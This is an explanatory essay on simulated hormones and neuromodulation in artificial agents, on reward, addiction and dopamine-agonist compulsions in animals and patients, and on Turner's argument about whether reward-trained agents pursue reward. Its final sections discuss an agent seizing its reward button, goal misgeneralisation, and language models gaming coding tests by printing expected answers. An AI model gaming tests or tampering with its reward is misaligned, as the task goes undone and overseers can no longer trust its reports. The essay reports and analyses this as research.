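A slap always produces Punishment, but a stroke produces Reward only if there is a drive for it to reduce, so a creature with no loneliness would get no Reward from it. Food works the same way. This makes the reward homeostatic, 18 years before Keramati and Gutkin set out their theory in full. The same object can also reward one creature and punish another. In one of Grand and colleagues' examples, a shower reduces tiredness and increases sleepiness. If it removes up to 10 units of tiredness and adds 5 of sleepiness, a tired creature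 gets 10 units of Reward and 5 of Punishment, while one that isn't tired gets only the Punishment.

The simulated chemistry has no prediction error. The amount of Reward depends on the creature's needs but not on what it expected, so the hundredth stroke for pushing a ball can teach as much as the first. The game contains poisonous plants, and a player could stroke a creature each time it ate one. If the strokes produced more Reward than the poison produced Punishment, the creature would learn to eat the plants.

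Grand and colleagues reported no measurements of learning. They called the project engineering rather than science and wrote that their results would be sales figures, which were not yet available because the game had not gone on sale. They observed that the creatures "appear to learn", and saw what looked like cooperation over a ball and chases caused by "unrequited love", but warned that observers tend to see human qualities in such behaviour. Their statement that creatures learn to eat when hungry but not when full is a deduction from the simulated chemical reactions. They could have run a simple experiment by raising some creatures without the Reward chemical and checking whether strokes still changed their behaviour.

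### Robots with artificial glands

In later robots, the simulated hormones usually affected the robot's immediate behavior without changing its weights. *Artificial Homeostasis* (Timmis and Neal, 2003) proposes an artificial endocrine system in which each gland is a small program that releases a hormone in response to the robot's sensors. The hormone decays by a fixed proportion at each step. Neurons with matching receptors multiply their inputs by the hormone's concentration, so the hormone changes their gain.

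The proposal included no experiment. Its formula multiplies each input to a neuron by a factor for every hormone, and each factor includes the connection's sensitivity to that hormone. A connection with a sensitivity of 0 to just one hormone therefore passes on nothing, although a hormone should have no effect on a connection that is insensitive to it.

Timmis, Neal and Murray (2010), in *A Neural-Endocrine Architecture for Foraging in Swarm Robotic Systems*, avoid this problem by giving each network a single hormone. Their simulated robots collect rubbish, take it to a bin and recharge when their batteries run low. Separate small networks steer the robot towards rubbish, the bin or a charger, and away from obstacles and other robots. The robot adds up the networks' outputs, so the network with the most hormone has the most influence. The concentration c of each hormone follows the rule

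c(next) = βc + αa / (1 + c)

where a is the activation of the gland, α is its release rate and β is the proportion of the hormone that survives each step. Dividing by 1 + c reduces the release when there is already plenty of hormone. If β is 0.9 and αa is 1, the concentration settles at 2.7, and if the activation doubles, it settles at 4.0. Without the division it would settle at 10 and then at 20, and one urgent need could drown out all the other networks. When the activation stops, the hormone takes about seven steps to fall by half, so the robot does not abandon its trip to the charger immediately.

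The researchers tested groups of one to seven robots in a world with 20 pieces of rubbish, running each group size ten times. The amount collected rose with group size up to five robots, then levelled off or fell as the robots got in one another's way. In one run with three robots, one crashed, the others ran into it, and the group collected only six pieces in 20 minutes.

These results show that the design can do the job, but not whether the hormones helped, because Timmis and colleagues didn't compare it with other approaches. They set the networks' weights by hand and by ordinary training, and chose the release and decay rates by trial, so the robots learned nothing while collecting rubbish. An earlier version did learn during use. *An adaptive neuro-endocrine system for robotic systems* (Timmis, Neal and Thorniley, 2009) reports that real robots learned associations between sensor readings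 and actions, and could cope when sensors deteriorated or failed.

Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero added simulated hormones to robots whose motivations combined internal needs with external stimuli to select actions. *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures* describes these hormone-like signals as a second layer of control that influences what the robot perceives. Avila-García and Cañamero tested this design in changing, unpredictable surroundings and analysed the behaviour that emerged. If a hormone makes food look more prominent to a hungry robot, the robot may behave as though it had learned something about food, even though no association has changed.

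### Networks that control their own plasticity

In another line of research, the network itself produces the signal that controls its learning. In 2008 Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues used simulated evolution to design networks for learning problems in T-shaped mazes. The networks could contain both ordinary neurons and modulatory neurons, which speed up or slow down changes to the connections at the neurons they reach. Networks learned better when modulatory neurons were available than when the researchers disabled them. Evolution could have left modulatory neurons out, so their presence in successful networks is also evidence that they were useful.

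Evolution is a slow way to design a large network. In "Backpropamine", published in 2019, Thomas Miconi and colleagues showed that gradient descent can train networks of this kind. Each connection has a fixed part and a part that changes while the network is in use:

effective weight = w + αH

ΔH = M × pre × post

Here H is a record of joint activity, as in Hebb's rule, and α sets how much this record affects the connection. The network computes the modulatory signal M itself. Suppose w is 0.2, α is 0.5, H starts at 0 and both neurons have an activity of 1. If M is 0.4, H rises to 0.4 and the effective weight doubles to 0.4. If M is −0.4, the effective weight falls to 0, and if M is 0, nothing changes. Training adjusts w, α and the connections that produce M. These stay fixed after training, but H keeps changing, so the network can still learn.

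In a further version, M acts on an eligibility trace, so it can also reinforce activity from a few moments earlier. This version is close to the brain's three-factor rule, but training shapes M into whatever signal improves later performance, which need not represent reward. Miconi and colleagues found that this kind of modulation improved performance on tasks with and without rewards. On a standard test of predicting text, their modulated networks also beat ordinary networks with the same number of parameters.

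### Three dials for impulse and caution

Fumarola and Ruan object in *Mood Manifolds* that networks like Backpropamine need extra weights and complicated training. Their alternative uses just three hand-set numbers, which they call a "mood". The first represents dopamine and multiplies the temporal-difference error. The other two represent serotonin. One rewards the agent for choosing more randomly, and the other subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent is near danger.

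They tested the moods in a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the agent earns 1 point for a pellet and loses 100 if a ghost catches it. They trained 36 combinations for 50,000 games each, with five repetitions. The baseline agent had a dopamine setting of 1 and both serotonin settings at 0.

| Setting | Average score | Games that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 134 | 2.1% |
| Danger penalty only | 115 | 0.7% |
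| Bonus for randomness only | 128 | 2.5% |

The agent avoids ghosts solely because of the danger penalty, which its designers calculated from the distance to a ghost and subtracted from its reward. This is a sensible method, but the link to serotonin adds little to it. The bonus for randomness, which is also supposed to represent serotonin, did not reduce collisions.

The effect of the dopamine setting is harder to explain. Raising it from 1 to 4 increased the average score to 155, and agents with this setting also collided more often. But multiplying every error by 4 amounts to raising the learning rate, which should affect only how fast the agents learn. Even that change should be small, because the training method, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. A constant multiplier therefore mostly cancels out when the bonus for randomness is 0. A limit on gradient size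 might account for some of the difference, but Fumarola and Ruan do not discuss this.

In Fumarola and Ruan's second test, agents crossed rooms containing lava to reach a single amulet worth 100 points, and lost 100 if they died. They report an average score of 116 for the high-dopamine agent, which died in 12.3% of games. Under those rules no score can exceed 100, and an agent that died that often could average at most about 75. Unless the actual rewards differed from the published ones, the figures are wrong.

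Fumarola and Ruan's main claim is that an agent can change its mood instantly, without any change to its weights, but their algorithm does not allow this. The three numbers appear only in the equations that update the weights, and the trained network chooses its actions without them. If its weights are frozen, an impulsive agent will stay impulsive whatever values the three numbers take. In the main experiments, each mood had its own agent, trained from scratch. The evidence for instant switching is a graph whose caption describes the traces as "illustrative". The rubbish-collecting robots' hormones, by contrast, do change behaviour while the weights stay fixed.

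### A controller for every neuron

Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, have much better evidence that modulation helps. They address loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained on many tasks in a row becomes worse at learning new ones. Their system has a main network and a second copy of its weights that changes slowly, as a running average. A smaller network, the controller, looks at each new input and at a summary of every neuron's recent activity. It then produces four numbers for each neuron. Two of these mix the main and averaged weights:

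effective weight = aθ + bφ

where θ is the main weight, φ is the averaged one, and a and b come from the controller. The third number changes how the neuron responds to negative inputs and the fourth is added to its output.

In these experiments, the network learns to label pictures from correct answers supplied during training, not from rewards. In the hardest tests, the labels are random and change with every task, so the network has to memorise them afresh each time. On one set of small photographs, NeuMoSync averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 38% for the best of the four rival methods in the main results. The gap was smaller on tasks with more regularity, such as 93% against 90% when the researchers shuffled the labels of whole categories. Two methods that practise on similar tasks beforehand did slightly better than NeuMoSync on one of the picture sets.

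The controller influences learning as well as behaviour. If a is 0.5, the gradient that reaches the main weight is half as large, and the resulting change counts for half as much in the effective weight, so the neuron learns a quarter as fast. Razavi Rohani and colleagues found that the average size of a fell sharply whenever the task changed. Under the theory that uncertainty raises the learning rate, it should have risen. The fall may still help because it also weakens the influence of what the network learned for the previous task.

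They also found a possible explanation for the fast memorising that has no obvious counterpart in the brain. In one layer, the main and averaged weights came to point in almost the same direction, while a and b often had opposite signs. The two sets of weights then mostly cancel, and what remains is very sensitive to small changes in a and b. For example, suppose the two sets have the same length and differ in direction by 5 degrees. With a at 1, changing b from −0.9 to −1.0 turns the effective weights by about 50 degrees. The controller could therefore prepare the network for a new task by slightly adjusting a few numbers, without relearning the weights. Razavi Rohani and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they describe their system as loosely inspired by biology.

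NeuMoSync is also not very hormone-like, because its signals differ from neuron to neuron and change with every picture.

### Chemical names for familiar methods

Other recent work relies more heavily on biology. In *Position Paper*, Li, Milling and colleagues (2026) argue that artificial networks lack a counterpart to neurotransmitters. They object that standard training applies the same kind of update to every weight, regardless of the weight's function or the network's state. They propose signals that would depend on the network's state and control which tasks take priority, which pathways learn and how quickly.

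They report no experiments, and one of their equations does not do what they want. It is meant to let some weights stay stable while others change:

new weight = f × (old weight − learning rate × gradient)

A low f erases the old weight instead of protecting it, because f multiplies the weight as well as the step. If f is 0.9 and the gradient is 0, a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.28 after ten steps. Another of their equations applies the signal only to the step, which would protect the weight.

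Li and colleagues also match chemicals to methods that engineers already use. For example, glutamate becomes ordinary positive weights, and acetylcholine and noradrenaline become adjustments to attention. These matches could suggest new experiments, but naming a familiar method after a chemical does not make it work better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how many signals a network would need, or whether they would help consistently on large, realistic problems.

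In *S-AI-Recursive* (Slaoui, 2026), simulated hormones control how long a system keeps improving its answer to a problem, step by step. One hormone, Clarifine, tends to rise as the answer becomes more certain, and another, Confusionin, stays high while the answer is uncertain. The system stops when its answer has almost stopped changing, Clarifine is high enough and Confusionin is low enough.

On mazes that the system could solve, this rule reduced the average number of steps from 20 to 11.3 without reducing the number solved. But the 20 steps were fixed in advance, so any rule that detected when a maze was finished would have saved some. On Sudoku puzzles the average fell from 18.4 steps to 2 because the system reused stored solutions to compatible earlier puzzles. A more informative comparison is with a simpler rule that checks only whether the answer has stopped changing. Slaoui's rule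 did better when the answer stalled before it was correct, but no better when random noise affected all the signals. A measure of confidence is therefore useful when it contains information that the simpler rule lacks, whether or not it has a biological name. These results are about when to stop working on a problem, and they provide no evidence about how reward should change learned associations.

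### Would a simpler signal do as well?

To find out whether a simulated chemical is worth including, an engineer has to replace it with something simpler and keep the rest of the agent the same.

| System | What the signal amounts to | Plainer version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand and colleagues' creatures | A reward equal to the fall in a need | None | Unknown |
| Timmis and colleagues' rubbish collectors | A slowly fading priority for each behaviour | None | Unknown |
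| Soltoggio and colleagues' evolved networks | A learning rate that the network controls | No modulatory neurons | Modulation learned better |
| Fumarola and Ruan's moods | A learning rate, a bonus for randomness and a danger penalty | One serotonin setting at a time | Only the penalty reduced collisions |
| Razavi Rohani and colleagues' controller | Four computed numbers per neuron | Four learned constants per neuron | The controller did much better |
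| Slaoui's stopping rule | Measures of confidence | Watching for change only | Better in some conditions |

Razavi Rohani and colleagues ran the most useful test for this question. When each neuron learned its own constants, with no controller to adjust them to the input, performance dropped sharply, so the neurons needed a signal that varied with the situation. However, a further comparison on the random labels shows that the controller did not have to be sophisticated.

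| Design | Average accuracy over all tasks | Over the last tenth of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-based controller | 65% | 69% |
| Simpler controller that applies the same rule to every neuron | 63% | 70% |
| Controller with no shared rule | 48% | 48% |
| A standard attention-based network, with no controller | 60% | 47% |

The simpler controller did as well as the attention-based one. The important choice was using the same learned rule for every neuron, perhaps because the controller can then apply what it learns about one neuron to all the others. The last row also shows that much of the early advantage over rival methods might have come from a different choice of network. The benefit of modulation becomes clear only late in the sequence, when the network without it has lost much of its ability to learn.

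The evidence supports control signals that depend on the agent's situation, especially when training or evolution can shape them, but it gives little support to copying particular chemicals. None of the successful signals had to match dopamine or serotonin. The two that did best against a plainer version were shaped by evolution in Soltoggio's networks and by gradient descent in NeuMoSync, rather than designed from a table of what each chemical does.

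The slowness of hormones might still be useful. Suppose a robot's battery reading flickers around the level at which it should recharge. A robot that responded to each reading would keep turning towards the charger and back again, while a hormone that takes several steps to fade would keep it on course. But apart from the limit on its release, this kind of artificial hormone is a running total that fades, and engineers have long used such totals to smooth unreliable measurements. Timmis and colleagues could have tested whether their robots needed this smoothing simply by multiplying each network's inputs by the current activation of its gland, instead of by the hormone, and counting the rubbish again.

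## Clinical and behavioural observation: when rewarded behaviour does harm

In principle, a player of *Creatures* could teach a creature to eat poisonous plants by stroking it each time it ate one. Real brains have the same weakness. Experimenters, drug users and doctors have found ways to trigger reinforcement without giving the body anything it needs.

### Rats that pressed for electricity

In the early 1950s James Olds, working with Peter Milner at McGill University in Montreal, passed brief electric currents through a wire in a rat's brain while the rat wandered an open enclosure. The rat kept returning to where it had received the current. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, the experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat switch on the current itself, and it worked energetically and persistently to do so. Olds and Milner published the discovery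 in 1954. X-rays suggested that the wire ended in or near the septal area, which sends fibres into a large bundle running through the hypothalamus. Rats later pressed levers especially vigorously to stimulate that bundle.

In one early survey of 76 points in rats' brains, the animals repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 and avoided stimulation at 11. In *Comparison of behaviors elicited by electrical brain stimulation in dorsal brain stem*, Ellman, Ackermann and colleagues (1975) recorded between 201 and 500 responses in 15 minutes at moderate rates and over 1,000 at the highest, which is more than one a second.

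Brain stimulation can also compete with food. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let rats press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. The rats had only an hour a day to get all their food. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of that hour pressing for stimulation that they began to starve.

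Hunger did little to protect the rats. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that wherever a current made rats eat, it also made them press for more current, and that depriving them of food often made them press much faster. In the homeostatic theory, a meal reinforces behaviour by reducing a need, but the current reinforces behaviour without reducing any need, so nothing stops the pressing. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice pressed a lever for five-second bursts of light that activated only their dopamine neurons, and the researchers found no sign that the mice had had enough.

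However, the starving rats had to fit eating and pressing for current into the same hour. Their behaviour shows that rats could choose the current over food when the two competed for limited time, but not that a rat with both levers available all day would stop eating.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

Drugs can do chemically what Olds's wire did electrically. David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), turned this idea into a model. He started from temporal-difference learning, in which the prediction error falls to 0 once an animal fully expects a reward. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish assumed that the brain registers a positive error after every dose, however much of the drug it expected. He called the drug's contribution D and changed the error to

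δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The error is the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so it is never less than D. If D is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, each dose raises the value of the situation that led to it by at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Suppose food and the drug each bring an ordinary reward of 1, neither is followed by anything of value, and both values start at 0.

| Times received | Value of food | Value of the drug |
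|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.48 |

The minimum causes the main harm because it keeps the drug's value rising. The value passes 2 at the 31st dose, and from then on the learner tends to choose the drug over an alternative worth twice as much. If the drug only added 0.5 to the error, its value would level off at 1.5, as though it were a somewhat larger reward.

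Redish contrasted this with the economic theory of rational addiction, in which users maximise their own benefit but give more weight to the short-term pain of quitting than to its long-term rewards. In his model, the drug makes the learner act against its own interests. The model also explains why a higher price reduces drug use less than it reduces the pursuit of natural rewards, since a fixed cost matters less as the drug's value grows. It fits an experiment in which rats' dopamine rose both at a signal for cocaine and at the cocaine itself. A fully expected natural reward does not produce the second rise.

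Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit in real brains, because the body compensates for repeated doses. In a version of the model where each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was similar.

### What happened when researchers tested it

The model predicts that learning about one cocaine cue will not block learning about a second, because an error of at least D remains even when the first cue already predicts the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this in rats that gave themselves cocaine and found that the first cue did block learning about the second.

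Redish's rule also implies that no dose can lower the drug's value. But Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, found that rats learned to prefer a lever less after it began to deliver a smaller dose. Under the rule, the drug also gains value when it is punished. If a severe shock counts as a reward of −10 and comes with the very first dose, the error is still 0.5. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* points out that real animals ignore such harm only after long drug use. It proposes a model with several levels, in which an abstract level that responds to punishment controls the choice early on. Lower levels, where the drug's value has been building up, take over only after many doses. This model also allows blocking.

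Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) defend the original prediction in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* by testing nicotine instead of cocaine. They argue that cocaine was a poor choice because it slows the removal of dopamine and inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, while nicotine increases the brief bursts that are supposed to carry the error. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. For ten days, a first cue accompanied the reward for half of the rats and came at other times for the rest. For four more days, a second cue accompanied the reward for all of them. The researchers then measured what share of their lever presses the rats made on a lever that produced only the second cue, with 50% meaning no preference.

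| Reward | First cue had already predicted it | First cue had not |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 59% | 69% |
| Nicotine | 57% | 55% |

The usual blocking occurred with food but not with nicotine. However, neither nicotine group clearly preferred the lever, so these rats may have learned too little about the second cue for blocking to show. The difference between the food and nicotine results was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Jaffe and colleagues found a stronger preference in the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue, but so few rats, selected in this way, are weak evidence.

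Cocaine use damages the error signal, though not in the way a permanent surplus would suggest. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in rats that had given themselves cocaine. When an expected reward failed to arrive, the neurons did not pause as they normally would, and their response to an unexpected reward was smaller and badly timed. Smith's *How Cocaine Rewires Brain’s Reward System* reports that Anna Konova and colleagues found weaker prediction-error signals in people with cocaine addiction, both in the ventral striatum and in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. These findings do not directly contradict Redish, whose extra error occurs when the drug arrives. They suggest that long use weakens learning from everything else, although comparing people with and without an addiction cannot show whether the weakness came first.

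If dopamine neurons fail to pause after a loss, that could be enough to keep a bad habit going. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* reports that cocaine and amphetamine made animals learn much more slowly from losses but no more slowly from wins. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 on half of the trials and nothing on the rest. An animal that learns equally fast from both outcomes will settle on a value of about 0.5. If it learns from losses at a fifth of the speed, the value settles at about 0.83, and if the rewards stop altogether, the animal takes five times as long to learn that they have. Bad choices therefore persist even though no value grows without limit.

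When rats can choose between cocaine and sweetened water, most take the water, however much cocaine they have had before, and only a small minority keep choosing the drug. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* explains why earlier experiments made cocaine look more valuable. Rats press a lever many times for cocaine partly because the last dose is still making them more active. When the researchers added ten minutes between rewards to let this effect wear off, rats worked only about as hard for cocaine as for sweet water.

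The strict form of Redish's model is therefore probably wrong for cocaine. He has since broadened his account. *A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) traces addiction to several vulnerabilities in how people and animals make decisions.

### Gambling and spending on Parkinson's drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells in the midbrain, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease. A Brief and Comprehensive Review* (Gatto and Aldinio, 2019) reports that this can lead to serious financial and legal trouble. Because nobody set out to reward these patients for gambling, they provide unusual evidence about what dopamine does outside the laboratory.

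The best-known study, DOMINION, covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that 17.1% of patients taking an agonist had at least one of these four disorders, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one.

Later surveys also link agonists to compulsive behaviour. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, 15.1% of patients reported compulsive shopping and 4.2% pathological gambling. Every compulsion in the survey was more common among patients on agonists than among those who had never taken them, and most were also more common than among former users. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found impulse control disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. Higher doses of agonists were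 associated with higher risk.

Rates from different studies are not comparable. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* cites a study in which 18.5% of patients who had not yet taken any dopamine drug had at least one compulsion, including 3.0% with compulsive buying and 1.2% with gambling. That total is higher than the Spanish figure, but the studies used different questionnaires and counted different behaviours, so the difference is not evidence that the drugs prevent compulsions. In another group of 103 untreated patients, 17.5% screened positive, about the same as healthy people, yet none met the formal criteria for a disorder. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, found estimates for Parkinson's patients that ranged from 2.6% to 34.8%.

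Even within one study, the patients on and off the drugs may differ in other ways, because no one assigned them to treatments at random. Patients who develop Parkinson's young are more likely to have compulsions, and if doctors also prefer agonists for younger patients, age could explain part of the gap. In the Spanish study, patients with compulsions more often had an impulsive personality or a history of such problems before they became ill. Some patients who stopped taking the drugs may have done so because they were gambling, which makes the comparison with them difficult to interpret. A one-time survey also cannot establish whether the drug or the gambling came first.

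Still, the drugs very probably cause many of these cases. The compulsions are linked to dose, and *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease* reports that lowering the dose usually helps to control them. A randomised trial that followed patients from their first tablet would give a better estimate of how many cases the drugs cause.

The reason may again involve losses. An agonist keeps acting on dopamine receptors between rewards, so it could hide the brief dip in dopamine that normally follows a losing bet, and the gambler would then learn only from wins. This explanation fits the animal experiments with cocaine and amphetamine, but the surveys cannot confirm it because they measured only behaviour. *Nonmotor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease in 2012* reports that some patients also crave the medicine itself, even without symptoms for it to relieve.

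### Wanting more without liking more

The rats may have pressed for the current because it felt good. Stimulating the part of the hypothalamus where rats press fastest has also made cats seem content. In 1936 two researchers stimulated more than 400 sites in cats' brains and found three that made the cats purr, all in that region, according to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*.

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career arguing against that assumption. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus of rats with a current that made them eat greedily. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more at a sweet taste. They did not, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust. The current had made them pursue food without making them like it more. In the complementary experiments, rats that had lost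 nearly all their dopamine still liked sugar but no longer sought it.

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson apply the distinction to addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to drugs and the cues that go with them. Wanting then grows while pleasure stays the same or fades, and a cue can bring the wanting back long after the person has stopped taking the drug. Someone can therefore crave a drug they no longer enjoy and sincerely wish to give up.

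Redish's model fits part of this. He notes that the value of a situation is closer to wanting than to liking, since it guides choices and does not measure pleasure. But in his model wanting has to build up dose by dose. Berridge accepted in Hear This Idea (2020) that dopamine neurons follow the temporal-difference model well when only new learning changes a reward's value. He objects to applying the model when a change in the body's state alters that value instead, as when animals short of salt immediately sought out salty water. If drugs or stress can change the brain's state in a similar way, a craving could grow sharply between doses.

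### Old tastes in new surroundings

Rewarded behaviour can also do harm when no drug or electrode has interfered with the learning system. For most of human history sugar was scarce, and a strong desire for sweet food helped people get enough energy. The same desire does harm where sugar is cheap and always available. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch.

In Redish's model, the drug corrupts the error signal. With sugar, by contrast, the brain may predict the reward perfectly and learn as it should, but the taste is no longer a good guide to what the body needs. The rats that worked as hard for sweet water as for cocaine were drinking saccharin, which has almost no food value, so sweetness was enough to reinforce the pressing.

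Mismatch explanations are easy to invent and hard to test, because nobody can measure how much a particular taste helped people who lived a hundred thousand years ago. The case for sugar is stronger than most, because sugar is clearly rich in energy and abundant today. But mismatch does not explain why some people overeat when others with the same food at home do not.

### Rewards that people refuse

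Reinforcement acts only on what an animal or a person has already done, so someone who has never taken heroin has no heroin habit for a reward to strengthen. Many such people expect that heroin would feel extremely good and that they would want more, and they avoid it for that reason. They are predicting what the rewards would do to them rather than learning from rewards they have received.

Refusing a drug doesn't necessarily show that a person aims at something other than reward, since the person may simply be patient. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 10 now and lowers reward by 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later losses add up to 19, so a person who cares only about total discounted reward should refuse. With a discount factor of 0.8, the losses add up to only 4, and the same person should accept.

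A better test is a drug with no unpleasant after-effects, such as a pill that guarantees lifelong pleasure but makes the user indifferent to their children. A person who maximised reward would take it. Many people would refuse, because they judge the offer by what they care about now, not by how satisfied they would be afterwards. Answers about an imaginary pill are weak evidence, but people also make real choices of this kind. Some gamblers ask casinos to ban them because they expect to want to gamble later and don't want to act on that desire.

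Foresight works best before the first dose, but users can still weigh alternatives after it. Redish cites experiments in which people chose cocaine less often the more money they were offered instead, and he suggests that this may be why treatment programmes that give vouchers to users who stay off drugs have some success. His model predicts that the vouchers work less well the longer someone has taken the drug.

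## Arguments: what reward leaves in an agent, and whether it can define what is good

An artificial agent trained by reward might pursue reward regardless of the consequences, or it might sometimes turn reward down, as a person does when they refuse heroin despite expecting it to be rewarding. An agent can become good at earning reward without caring about reward itself, just as a person can eat well without thinking about dopamine. Textbooks encourage people to expect agents to pursue reward because they describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal.

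### Does an agent trained by reward want reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, challenged the textbook picture in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without the task being done to having the task done without reward. For example, it would rather get the usual reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward. The definition depends only on what the agent chooses, so an agent can qualify without an explicit idea of reward.

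Turner's argument begins with how reward changes a learner. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. When you take a bite, the taste triggers a reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the bite. These may include thinking that the evening would be fun and that the pizza shop was nearby, taking out your wallet, and raising the slice to your mouth. These thoughts and actions are about friends, shops and pizza, so you become more inclined to pursue those things.

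Turner's next premise is that reward strengthens thoughts the learner actually has, and does not automatically add the thought "this will be rewarding". If you had gone to the shop because you expected a reward, the pizza would have strengthened that motive, and after enough repetitions you might care about little besides reward. Turner accepts that an agent could become a reward optimizer this way, but he sees no reason to expect that most agents start out with that motive.

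The last part of the argument concerns an agent that finds out how its training works. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot becomes good at spotting rubbish and carrying it to the bin, and later learns that the button changes its behaviour. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since its training has strengthened the pursuit of rubbish, not of button presses. A clever robot would also foresee that pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing and lead it to put away less rubbish in future. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

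The argument therefore depends on the agent acquiring aims about the world before it learns about reward, because those aims then give it a reason not to change itself. Turner expects such an agent to care a little about reward, but not as its main motive.

Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and few humans make that their goal. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a red object, training favors an agent that wants to reach red objects as much as one that wants reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated something similar by training an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to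 the right-hand end. It had learned to pursue something that accompanied reward in training, but not what its designers intended.

Mathematical proofs also show that some learners end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that these proofs assume the learner tries everything. If cocaine were rewarding enough to such a learner, its value would spread back through every situation that could lead to it, until the learner would cross the world to get some. Real agents do not explore like this, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An agent might still press its reward button by accident early in training and learn to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences of pressing it, for the same reason that parents would keep cocaine away from a baby.

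His pizza example supports his argument less than it seems to. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He adds that he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's prediction error, and the two seem to be different. But if his guess is right, people care about at least one internal effect of eating as well as the food.

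### Agents that plan, and agents that generalise

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to agents that are trained with policy-gradient methods and have no explicit model of the world. An agent that plans can aim at reward directly by predicting the reward from each course of action and choosing the one with the highest. If it can foresee that seizing the button would bring more reward than collecting rubbish, the calculation favors seizing it.

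The limit also excludes less than it seems to, because a policy-gradient method can produce a network that adapts its behaviour to get reward, even though the method itself does no planning. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A network with no memory learns to press the left lever. If the engineer then freezes the weights and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pressing the left one. Now suppose a network with a memory receives its past rewards as input, and the engineer often switches the rewarded lever during training. This network can learn to change levers after a few unrewarded presses, and it will keep doing so with its weights frozen.

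This example shows that Turner's conclusion does not follow from the training method alone. It leaves open whether the network is a reward optimizer in his sense, because the task itself is to get the payments. To find out, an engineer would have to separate doing the task from pursuing reward, perhaps by adding a third action that displays a payment on the network's input when neither lever has paid.

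Training on a wide range of tasks may also favour reward as a goal. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 different tasks, including mazes and sonnets. A motive to find the exit helps only in the mazes, while a motive to do whatever earns reward can help in all 1,000, so training has far more opportunities to strengthen it. Turner raised this possibility himself and replied that a motive to do whatever the current task requires would help just as often. He is right that the rewards alone cannot favour either motive. The outcome would then depend on which motive is easier for the network to represent, and the argument from pizza does not settle that.

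Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the training process with the agent it produces. Turner describes questioning the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which Bengio presented agents trained by reinforcement learning as reward maximisers. A reader suggested that Bengio might have meant only that training searches for policies with high reward, which Turner does not deny. Turner thought Bengio meant that the trained agents themselves seek to maximise reward. If so, Bengio's claim needs a separate argument, because searching for high-reward policies does not necessarily produce an agent that seeks reward.

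### Cheating on the task and wanting the reward

Some language models have since behaved in a way that looks like evidence against Turner. When asked to write a program that passes a set of tests, they write code that simply prints the expected answers. Olli Järviniemi praised Turner's essay in a review, later withdrew the praise, and then restored it with a clarification. He thinks various kinds of reward-seeking are very likely, and he cites this sort of cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a real example.

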